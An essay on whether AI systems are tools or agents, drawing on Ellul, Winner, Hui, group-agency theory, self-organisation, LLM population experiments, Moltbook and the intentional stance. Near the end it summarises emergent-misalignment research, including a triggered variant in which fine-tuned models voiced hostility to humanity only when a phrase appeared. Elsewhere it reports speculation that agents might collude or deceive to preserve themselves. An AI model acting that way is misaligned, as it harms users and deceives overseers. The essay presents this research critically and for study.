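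Events have largely borne out the economic part, at least for AI agents in the industry's sense. A commenter in *AGI isn't just a technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls that in June 2020 someone connected OpenAI's language model to a computer's command line and tried to make it autonomous. In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year, according to *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025*, a New Yorker article that RealClearBooks reposted. Companies built most of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index on the same families of models that answer questions in chat windows.

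As the article's title suggests, the first year went less well than Altman had hoped. One likely reason is that agents were unreliable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any error ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and by late 2026 they routinely handle long programming jobs. Programming suits them partly because they can run the code and see whether it works.

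The technical part of Gwern's argument has a more mixed record. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve how models reason, as the argument would suggest. But these models acquired most of their knowledge earlier, in pre-training, where they had no actions to choose, which is closer to how one would build a tool.

Gwern expects the market to push in one direction, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to push in the other. Both pressures are real, and which one is stronger probably depends on who is harmed by mistakes. If a company's agent writes faulty code, the company's own programmers have to fix it, so the company has reason to check. If the agent wrongly turns down a stranger's application, most of the harm falls on the stranger, who may never learn of the mistake. Companies are therefore likely to remove people from such decisions too soon.

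These points don't make it wrong to want AI kept as a tool, but they do suggest that wanting it won't be enough. A RAND report on the economics of AI compares an "Agent World" with a "Tool World", which it defines by a restriction on what AI may do. Ober and Tasioulas propose one such restriction, a qualified right to a human decision. It would bar AI systems from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. For example, a family refused a mortgage by a bank's AI system could insist that a person review the case. Because rival banks would face the same rule, none could gain an advantage by removing its human reviewers.

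## The case that the whole technological system is what runs itself

Some writers think that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and escapes human direction, even if every machine works as its designers intended. This thesis is called autonomous technology. For example, a bank that dismisses its human loan reviewers because its rivals have dismissed theirs may be doing something that none of the banks wanted, since each might have kept its reviewers if the others had. No machine has escaped anyone's control, but the result depends more on the banks' situation than on what their managers want. These writers think much of modern life works this way.

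The idea that the technological system as a whole runs itself is much older than AI. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner lists believers from Thomas Carlyle to Kurt Vonnegut. He admits that the idea is "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asks why so many sensible people have held it. If they are right, the arrangement of machines, firms and habits around an AI program matters more than whether the program is a tool or an agent.

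### Ellul on technique

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, gave the thesis its strongest form in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He wrote about "technique", which includes machines and every rational method of getting a result, such as police procedure or advertising. People have always had techniques, but Ellul thought that older societies used them in a few areas of life and fitted them to local customs, and that this began to change in the late eighteenth century (Heystee, 2023, *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*).

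According to Ellul, once people judge methods by their efficiency, they have very little left to choose. Picking the method that yields more for the same effort is no more a personal decision than seeing that four is more than three. The new method then causes problems that only further technique can solve. Productive factories needed workers and customers close together, so people moved to cities, which needed planners as well as mass entertainment to make life there bearable. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) gives a later example, in which power stations caused acid rain and the response was chimney scrubbers and a market in emissions permits. Each solution ties more fields together, until nobody can remove one part without disturbing the rest.

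Hanks and Hanks compare the process to a ratchet. Japan's rulers suppressed firearms for a time because guns undermined the samurai, but they did so while the country was isolated. Japan started making guns again when foreign powers threatened it in the nineteenth century. A society can give up a technology but, like the banks, it will struggle to stay without it when its rivals have it.

Ellul often writes as if technique were a person with demands. Heystee points out that he didn't mean this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do. His claim is about which considerations people give the most weight when they decide. This makes it easier to believe and to check, but some of it doesn't fit the evidence. Ellul held that scientists had to develop the atomic bomb before they could develop nuclear power. But a reactor in Chicago produced the first controlled chain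 reaction in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. The reactor was part of the bomb project, but that was because a government at war wanted a bomb.

Heystee uses Ellul to argue that technology is already out of control because society pursues efficiency instead of any human end, and that people who fear a rogue AI in the future overlook this. On this account, engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier technology had produced more data than anyone could handle, and curiosity and money had little to do with it. That explanation is hard to believe of companies that build language models largely because they expect to sell them.

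### Drift and reverse adaptation

Winner took the idea from Ellul but dropped most of the inevitability. He describes "technological drift", in which people introduce many technologies for narrow reasons, and the technologies interact to produce results nobody intended.

His best example comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. Herders saw that snowmobiles would let them do the annual roundup in one operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their animals. The reindeer went wild again, and then only organised groups of snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families also had to sell their stock to buy and run snowmobiles. Within a few years a society of near equals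 had become unequal, and some herdsmen were working for wages.

The herders bought snowmobiles freely and for good reasons, but nobody chose the inequality that resulted. Winner thinks this kind of drift is a problem for democratic politics, which relies on people organising to defend their interests. The families who lost their herds couldn't have organised against the snowmobile in time, because they didn't know it might harm them. Winner concedes that unintended consequences are nothing new, and quotes a warning about them from Solon of Athens. Modern societies differ mainly in how fast and how widely their innovations spread.

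Winner's other main idea is "reverse adaptation", which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". American college entrance exams were an example in the 1970s. A computer could score only what pupils showed by filling in squares on an answer sheet, so pupils and teachers concentrated on that. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers said schools wouldn't value writing if the exam didn't require it. The test was meant to measure how well schools were educating people, but it changed what they taught. Something similar may have happened at Facebook, where it was much easier to measure how long people spent on the site than whether that time did them any good.

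Whole organisations can do this too. Once NASA had put men on the Moon, it needed a new reason to keep its engineers and contractors together. Winner sums up its case for more money as "Give the system something to do. Anything." He makes the same point about military aircraft, arguing that even if the country doesn't need a new bomber, the manufacturers need the contract and several cities need the manufacturers. This pressure doesn't always work. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, another of Winner's examples, in 1971.

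### Machines that organise people

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who teaches at Erasmus University Rotterdam, thinks machines now do much of the organising that people in offices do in most of these stories. He distinguishes the "organized inorganic", tools that people have arranged for their own use, from the "organizing inorganic", machines that work by feedback and arrange what is around them, including people. The phrases are the titles of successive chapters in his 2019 book, according to Digital Milieu's *Recursivity and Contingency* page.

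The difference is partly that a mechanical watch stops if one gear fails, while a feedback machine can adjust to an unexpected event. Hui calls this "recursivity", a loop that comes back slightly different each time, like a spiral. Hui told Geert Lovink, in an interview published when the book came out, that large systems built this way are now "the organizing agents of human lives and social orders".

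A navigation app is a small example. It sends drivers down a side street, detects the jam they cause there, and sends the next drivers somewhere else. No engineer planned the resulting traffic, and the app's users are themselves part of the loop. Erkan (2020), in *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, mentions a larger example from Hui's book, the Google algorithms that continually take in data about their users and turn it into useful information.

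*ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023) criticises the ideas that such machines are imitation people and that they will bring about the end of the world. Hui points out that learning machines still need people, often poorly paid workers in developing countries, to tell them which answers are right. He also rejects the idea that technology can develop in only one direction, and hopes that different cultures will develop different kinds.

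His 2026 book *Kant Machine* has prompted disagreement about how much independence he thinks these loops give a machine. Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, accuses him of moving too quickly from feedback to learning, from learning to reflection, and from reflection to autonomy. Training a language model and generating text with it both involve returning to an earlier state, but normally only training changes the weights. The system doesn't decide what counts as an error in either case. Lee borrows Immanuel Kant's example of a roasting spit that turns by itself once someone has wound it up. Lee thinks blurring these differences makes AI look more autonomous than it is and hides the companies, workers and political aims behind it.

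David Roome's *Book Review* (2026) reads the same book in nearly the opposite way. Roome takes Hui to say that AI "remains bound to mechanical and statistical operation" and that current systems fall short of genuine moral action. In a July 2026 interview, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, Hui rejected the assumption that more data will automatically make machines more intelligent. That fits Roome's reading better.

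Lee and Roome disagree more about Hui than about AI, since neither thinks today's systems give themselves their own laws. Lee's objection is also compatible with Hui's earlier distinction, because a navigation app organises traffic even if someone else chose its target. But calling the app an "organizing agent" makes it easier to forget that someone did choose the target.

### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

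Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also think that people should look at the wider system, but they draw a more deflationary conclusion. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that it is a mistake to treat large models primarily as intelligent agents. Like writing and print, a large model lets people use information that others have accumulated. It also reorganises that information, as markets and bureaucracies do.

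The price of wheat, for example, reflects what many people know about harvests, shipping and the demand for bread, though a buyer sees only a number. A bureaucracy turns complicated lives into entries on a form. A language model compresses an enormous amount of writing into weights, which it can use to summarise or imitate that writing. If the woman going to Lisbon asks it which district to stay in, the answer depends on what many earlier travellers wrote. On this view, it makes no more sense to ask what the model wants than to ask what the price of wheat wants.

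AI can still do harm on this view, as markets and bureaucracies can. Wheat can become too expensive for the poor without anyone deciding that they should go hungry, and an official category can ruin a family that doesn't fit it. Farrell and his co-authors can therefore accept that large models will have enormous effects that nobody chose, while denying that the models are agents. The remedies they have in mind are also social, like the libel laws and financial regulators that helped people learn to live with print and markets.

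The comparison to libraries and prices suits a trained model better than an AI agent in the industry's sense. When a flight sold out, the system that made the Lisbon booking tried another airport, which a price doesn't do. The model inside that system may be something like a library, but the system as a whole isn't much like one, because it can spend money and has a list of tasks to carry out.

### Whether people make every choice

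Critics of the idea of autonomous technology reply that people and institutions make every choice in these stories. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defined technology as "humanity at work", and thought that calling it autonomous treats an abstraction as a thing that acts. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending whom Winner quotes, made the same point about weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He worried that people who believe in a runaway weapons system will stop looking for whoever is running it.

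One of Winner's examples supports his critics. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm, having ordered the German army to mobilise, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt its advance in the west. Moltke said it couldn't be done, because each of the 40 army corps needed about 6,000 railway cars, all running to a fixed timetable. Winner presents this as a system that even an emperor couldn't stop. But he also reports the historian Barbara Tuchman's evidence that the advance could have been stopped. If so, the obstacle was largely Moltke's mistaken belief that it couldn't.

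Hanks and Hanks cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 to show that large technologies override public resistance. The act limited how much American nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, because insuring them fully would have cost too much. Society was clearly adapting itself to a technology, but Congress could have rejected the law.

But people can choose every step without anyone choosing the outcome. Pitt is right that people chose each snowmobile, and Winner is right that no one chose what the snowmobiles did to the Skolt Sámi. Ellul's critics do have a practical advantage over him, because they can say whose decision to contest. Winner came to share some of their frustration, and in *Effective Resistance to Technology* (2024) he complains that Ellul's account is too general to help anyone resist a particular technology, including AI.

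### Whether the system could be an agent

If the technological system produces results that nobody chose, is it an agent? In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for being one. An agent must represent how things are, be motivated towards how they should be, and be able to act when the two don't match. It must also be reasonably consistent. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. They argue that a group of people can also be an agent, over and above its members.

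The reason has to do with voting. Suppose a bank's three directors agree that the bank should buy an AI system to decide mortgage applications if, and only if, it is accurate and will save money.

| | Is it accurate? | Will it save money? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors take a majority vote on each question, the bank will hold that the system meets both conditions and still refuse to buy it. They could let the first two votes decide whether to buy, but then the bank buys a system that two of its three directors oppose. Or they could keep the refusal and give up one of the other answers, which most of them support. Either way, a consistent bank must hold at least one view that most of its directors reject. So even if Pitt is right that people cast every vote, the decision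 can still be the bank's rather than the sum of the directors' decisions.

NASA passes this test fairly easily. It had aims, kept track of the facts, and acted when its future was in danger. The most agent-like behaviour in Winner's book comes from organisations like this, with budgets and people in charge, and not from technology as a whole. The test also separates government departments from markets, the two things to which Farrell and his co-authors compare large models. A government department can be a group agent, but a market ordinarily can't, because buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and the market has no procedure for forming a view of its own.

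Technology as a whole is much more like the market. Its most obvious goal would be Ellul's efficiency, but efficiency is output for a given input, and someone has to decide what counts as output. In 1914, the French and German armies were both trying to be efficient, but at opposing goals, since each wanted to defeat the other. Even if competition weeds out the inefficient everywhere, and so corrects the system as a whole, natural selection also weeds out the unfit, and hardly anyone thinks it is an agent. Ellul's system therefore fails the test. People can still lose control to something that isn't an agent, though, which is the fear behind "gradual disempowerment".

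A network of AI systems might come closer to having a goal of its own. Suppose the airline's pricing software, the booking site and the travellers' AI agents all began working towards the same result, and changed tactics together when travellers resisted. It would then be reasonable to say that the network had a goal, even if no company had given it one. Such coordination might be easier because so many AI agents run on the same few models. But copies of the same model can still pursue different goals. For example, two copies working for different travellers can bid against each other for the last room.

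## Whether AI organises itself in ways people cannot foresee

Whether AI organises itself depends on what self-organisation means. Scientists and philosophers have used several definitions, ranging from one loose enough to include snowflakes to one so strict that no machine can meet it.

### Four meanings of self-organisation

Immanuel Kant used the idea of self-organisation to separate living things from watches. In section 65 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he wrote that each wheel in a watch moves other wheels and is there for their sake, but no wheel makes another wheel. The watch's form comes from a watchmaker, who had an idea of the whole before making any of the parts. A watch doesn't replace a missing part, repair itself or produce more watches, but a tree does all three. It turns soil and air into wood, its leaves feed the trunk that holds them up, and it seeds other trees.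 Kant called such a thing "an organised and self-organising being", because each part helps to produce the others. He added that people have to judge living things this way, but that this doesn't prove nature has purposes.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped introduce the term "self-organizing" into science in 1947. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that, strictly speaking, no machine organises itself.

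Ashby's argument starts from his definition of a machine, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *MACHINE* gives as a system in which "the specification of a state determines the subsequent state". If the present state is s, the next state is f(s), where f is a fixed rule. Ashby called f the machine's "organisation", so a machine that organised itself would have to change f.

A counter can follow one fixed rule from the start: at each step, add one if the number is below five, and otherwise add two. When it reaches five and starts going up by two, it seems to change its own rule, but it is still following the same one.

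If the counter also has a switch, x, its next state is f(s, x). When someone flips the switch, the counter starts to follow a different rule, but the counter doesn't flip the switch itself. If we count the switch as part of the machine, the state becomes the pair (s, x), and a fixed rule g leads from each pair to the next as long as nothing outside interferes. The larger machine never changes g. So either the rule stays the same or the change comes from something coupled to the machine. Ashby concluded that "the part S can be self-organizing within the whole S+x" (quoted in Berrisford, 2017, *More on self-organisation varieties*).

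Ashby accepted that, by this standard, brains don't organise themselves either. An online notebook entry on his work, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, objects that most people don't use the term this way. Ashby also allowed a looser use, in which separate parts join up, and called it "perfectly straightforward". But he denied that a machine could, entirely by itself, go from behaving badly to behaving well. His argument is most useful as a prompt to look for x and find out who supplies it.

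The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set a standard closer to Kant's example of the tree. In a book first published in 1972, they described living things as "autopoietic", or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own parts, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings, and those parts keep the processes going. A cell's chemistry builds its membrane, and without the membrane the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. A whirlpool keeps its shape but isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't make the water it consists of.

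The loosest meaning of self-organisation is the most common one in science today. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, suggests that people can describe a system as self-organising when its elements interact to produce a global pattern or function. Crystals and flocks of birds both qualify. He sees self-organisation as a way of describing systems rather than a property they have, and he borrows an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. A physicist would say that ice cream left on a table is losing its order, but someone waiting for it to soften could say it was organising itself into a better dessert. Gershenson thinks the sensible question is when the description is useful.

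### What organises a network during training

A small experiment illustrates the kind of order that training can produce. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. They gave it the answers to 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it got those right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorised the list. After much more training it got the others right too. When the researchers examined the network's internal calculations, they found that it was converting each number into positions on circles and combining these using trigonometric identities that nobody had programmed into it.

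This is self-organisation in Gershenson's sense, and the description is useful because we can't learn how the network adds without looking at how its weights work together. In 2003 Gershenson and Francis Heylighen wrote in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that most artificial systems are hard to see as self-organising, but trained networks are now a large exception.

Ashby's argument also fits training well. The network is S, and x is the training software, which contains the examples, the objective (the measure of success) and the optimiser (the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight). Ashby had described a similar arrangement in his homeostat, a machine meant to show how an organism adapts. If one of its essential variables went outside the safe range, a higher level reset the connections in the lower level at random, and the machine recovered if the new connections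 happened to bring the variable back into range. A modern optimiser calculates its adjustments instead of making them at random, but in both cases something coupled to the network changes it, by a standard that comes from outside the network.

People supply that standard, along with the data and the optimiser. If they don't like the results, they start again with different data. Developers have handed some of this work to AI models, which write training examples and score other models' answers. As that continues, more of x will consist of AI, and it will become more reasonable to say that AI as a whole is organising itself. But someone still tells the scoring model what a good answer is. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, wrote that no existing software agents set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. If the boundary includes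 the developers and the markets they sell to, the question becomes Ellul's, about technology as a whole.

A trained network only partly meets Kant's standard. During training, the right adjustment to each weight depends on the current values of the others, so the parts shape one another, unlike the wheels of a watch. There was also no designer with an idea of the finished whole, since Nanda and his colleagues had to discover how their own network worked. But the network can't regrow a damaged layer, and if part of the file is lost, someone has to restore it from a copy.

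For the same reason, a language model cannot achieve autopoiesis. It makes neither its chips nor its electricity, and it does not maintain a boundary. Gardner and Baulin deny that language models are true agents partly for these reasons, but whether an agent has to maintain itself is a separate dispute.

### Groups that agree without a leader

Order can also form between models after training. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a game about names. *Science Advances* published the results in 2025.

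Researchers ran 24 copies of a language model and repeatedly paired them at random. In each round, both copies picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost the same number if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds. The researchers didn't tell the copies that they belonged to a group, and didn't reward agreement across the group.

At first several letters were about equally popular. Then one took over, until every copy used it every time. This happened with all four models the team tested, and three of them settled on a letter by the group's 15th round. It also happened with groups of 200 and with a list of all 26 letters.

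When the whole alphabet was available, the groups always settled on A, because individual copies strongly preferred it from the start. In games with only two letters, the copies had no significant preference on their first move, yet the groups still favoured one letter. Whichever letter a copy had played in the first round, it nearly always kept it after matching its partner (99.4 per cent of the time in one set of tests) and nearly always switched after failing to match (97.3 per cent). But by the third round the copies had mixed memories, and the model responded to these unevenly. After one particular pair of failures it chose M 85 per cent of the time, while after the same history with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this built up as the copies played one another.

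Testing a single copy on its first move would not have revealed the group's preference, which is a practical problem for developers who test models one at a time. Ashery and colleagues also added a few copies that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that letter. It took more of them to replace the letter that groups naturally favoured.

The experiment shows that a group of models can settle on something nobody chose for it. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the models are agents, because the researchers supplied the incentive to match. A simple mathematical model of the same game, whose imaginary players just remember words and guess, also reproduces how the groups converged.

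Three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute take the result much further in an essay for the institute. They list it among the signs that AI agents interacting on a large scale could start colluding and deceiving, perhaps to preserve themselves. But agreeing on a letter when there are points for agreeing isn't collusion against anybody. Their more modest argument, that each agent can work as intended while the group does something no one intended, is better, and the two-letter games support it.

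### Moltbook

A much larger but far messier test began in January 2026, when Moltbook opened, a discussion site like Reddit on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and started to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Most of this probably began with people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much. The software behind the agents starts each one at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and possibly post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, but its owner can tell it to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a perfectly regular account scores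 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li traced six of the viral episodes to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all the comments on the site.

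Timing is only indirect evidence of who was in charge. Promotional language, another possible sign of a human hand, was no more common among irregular accounts than among regular ones. Li takes this to mean that the two signs measure different things. That may be so, but then neither confirms the other. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This shows that the irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not who thought of the posts. Owners had written personality files for the regular agents too.

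In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found very few signs that the agents influenced one another as people in a community do. The average content of the site soon became steady, but individual agents kept to their own subjects, and votes and replies did little to change what they wrote next. No lasting leaders emerged. The researchers call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that how an agent's posts changed over time depended mostly on its model or its original instructions.

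Yet as a group, the agents behaved surprisingly like human users. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tracked Moltbook until October, covering about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from some 185,000 active agents. As on human sites, a few posts drew enormous attention, most drew hardly any, and interest faded with time. A ten-hour-old post got new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But upvotes rose more slowly with comments than they do on Reddit, where a post with ten times the comments has about ten times the upvotes. On Moltbook it had only about six times as many. Discussions also grew without forming longer chains of replies, because most agents replied to the original post and few replied to each other. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90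 per cent.

These findings are compatible. A site that ranks posts by votes will tend to concentrate attention on a few of them, whoever is reading, and new posts will push old ones out of sight. So the crowd could produce human-looking statistics even if its members had almost no effect on one another's opinions. The site organised itself in Gershenson's sense, but its agents showed less sign of forming a society with a direction of its own than the 24 copies in the letter game, which had been given something to agree about.

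Moltbook is weak evidence about how future groups of agents will behave. Its agents had no common task and little reason to adapt to each other, whereas companies are building other groups of agents specifically to work together.

### Wiener and Samuel

People have argued since at least 1960 about whether they can foresee what such machines will do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them dangerous as well as effective. He wanted to refute the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it.

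Wiener's main example was a program that played draughts (checkers). A simple draughts program gives fixed weights to factors like the number of pieces and how freely they can move, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also goes back over past games and changes the weights to whatever would have distinguished the wins from the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

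Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might not do so in time. A driver who notices a wall too late will hit it, however good the brakes are. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that had learned to fight from war games and won on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

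Arthur Samuel, one of the programmers in Wiener's story, replied in *Science* that September. He was the IBM engineer who had written the best-known draughts program. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out that hasn't been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. He didn't change his mind later. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

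Most of Wiener's argument holds despite Samuel's reply. The factory owner goes bankrupt even if every bottle carries out his own intention, because he couldn't see what the machine had derived from his wish for bottles until it was too late. Wiener's argument doesn't require the machine to have a will. He compared it to the broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which nearly drowns the boy by doing exactly what he told it to do.

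Where they do conflict, deep learning has made Samuel's position harder to hold. In the draughts programs, people chose the list of things to consider, and the machine only adjusted how much each one counted. Samuel could reasonably say that the rules for deriving its "subsidiary intentions" were his. Nobody supplies such a list for a modern network. The people who trained Nanda's network specified how it should learn, but not that it should add with circles. So "nothing comes out which has not been put in" now holds only if putting in a learning method counts as putting in everything a machine could learn by it.

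It doesn't follow that the network has a will. Samuel may have been right that a machine has none, but wrong about how much his successors would understand.

### What researchers can predict and what has surprised them

Some things about language models are predictable. Developers measure a model's "loss", which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that average loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. When neither data nor computing power limits the model, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is roughly the number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights therefore has a loss about 16 per cent lower. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*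 (2023).

An insurer makes the same kind of prediction when it estimates roughly how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so it can't be used to predict what a model will do when a particular person asks a particular question. OpenAI also managed to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but the same report describes a task on which earlier models had got worse as they grew and GPT-4 suddenly did well.

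The best-documented surprise so far concerns character more than ability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers contained dangerous advice or claims such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

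The team also trained models on variations of the examples. Secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user explained that it was for a computer security class. The bad code alone therefore can't have been the cause, and it mattered what kind of assistant would write such code in that situation. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase, and the model gave its alarming answers only when that phrase was present. A test without the phrase would have missed the problem. When *Nature* published the work in January 2026, the reported rate had reached 50 per cent in some cases.

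Before publication, the original team surveyed other researchers, who found the result highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. They then produced the same effect more cleanly by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

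Within months, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the affected models that they called a "toxic persona", which was most active on text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in an affected model reduced such answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that a language model produces characters. A helpful assistant wouldn't secretly sabotage its user's code, so training a model on sabotaged code makes it more likely to produce a malicious character, one that is also hostile to humans.

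This explanation makes the result seem almost obvious, and researchers can now test for it. Wiener expected such understanding to come eventually. In this case it came in time, because the models were in a laboratory and nobody was relying on them. Samuel would have found the result harder to explain. The training procedure did exactly what its programmers had specified, so the result wasn't a malfunction, yet nobody had intended the models to be hostile to humanity or specified a rule for deriving that hostility.

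### Why being unpredictable doesn't make something an agent

Harari told *Noema* that something isn't AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. But being unpredictable doesn't make something an agent, since the weather is unpredictable too. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run, but typed in 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The simulated weather soon looked nothing like the earlier run, even though the simulation had no goals and only followed a dozen fixed equations.

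Chatbots are unpredictable partly because the software around a language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Developers can turn this randomness off, after which the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. This removes much of the unpredictability but makes no obvious difference to whether the system is an agent.

Agents can also be very predictable. Someone playing chess against a much stronger player can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the stronger player's next move. (Anyone who could always predict it could play just as well.) The result is predictable because the stronger player will choose whatever moves lead to a win, as Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. Weather forecasts, by contrast, are most accurate for the next few hours and of little use a month ahead.

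If anything about predictability is a sign of agency, it is this mixture of unpredictable steps and a predictable outcome. In the Lisbon booking, nobody could have said beforehand which airport the AI agent would choose, but it was likely to get the woman to Lisbon for under 600 euros. The models in the emergent-misalignment experiments mostly lacked this mixture. They gave hostile answers to some questions and ordinary answers to most, and the answers didn't make progress towards any goal. People's failure to foresee the hostile answers shows only that they didn't understand the effects of training.

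Reaching a predictable result by an unpredictable path doesn't prove agency either. The detailed path of a marble dropped into a bowl is hard to predict, but the marble always comes to rest at the bottom. Ashby wrote that every machine, "as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection", in a passage reproduced by Principia Cybernetica Web. But if someone glues a ridge across the inside of the bowl, the marble may get stuck behind it, whereas the booking system tried another airport when it found a flight sold out.

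## Tests that judge agency by behaviour

The marble stuck behind a ridge and the booking system that tries another airport behave differently. Some philosophers and computer scientists think such differences are enough to separate agents from everything else, at least for the more basic kind of agency. Their tests don't require a system to be conscious or to have chosen its own goals.

### The intentional stance

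The American philosopher Daniel Dennett put forward the best-known version in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He described three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it will work as its maker intended, and so, without knowing what is inside an alarm clock, expects it to ring at the set time. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true.

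A chess program is a good candidate for the intentional stance. A person could in principle work out its next move by going through its code line by line, but this would take far too long. It is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett holds that people are justified in saying a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal helps them predict what it does. They needn't find anything further inside it.

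The standard rules out rocks, because saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill adds nothing to what gravity already explains. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) excludes pocket calculators too. A calculator doesn't seek out or maintain any particular state, so crediting it with the goal of calculating correctly doesn't help predict its behaviour.

But usefulness seems to depend on who is doing the predicting. Crediting a thermostat with a desire for 20 degrees might help a small child predict what it will do, but an engineer who knows how it works gains nothing by it. Dung replies that a goal in this sense is an objective pattern in behaviour, which the intentional stance only makes visible. The booking system would have tried the second airport even if nobody had been watching. The reply is fair for the booking system, but it doesn't settle how strong a pattern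 has to be to count as a goal.

### How much a goal helps with prediction

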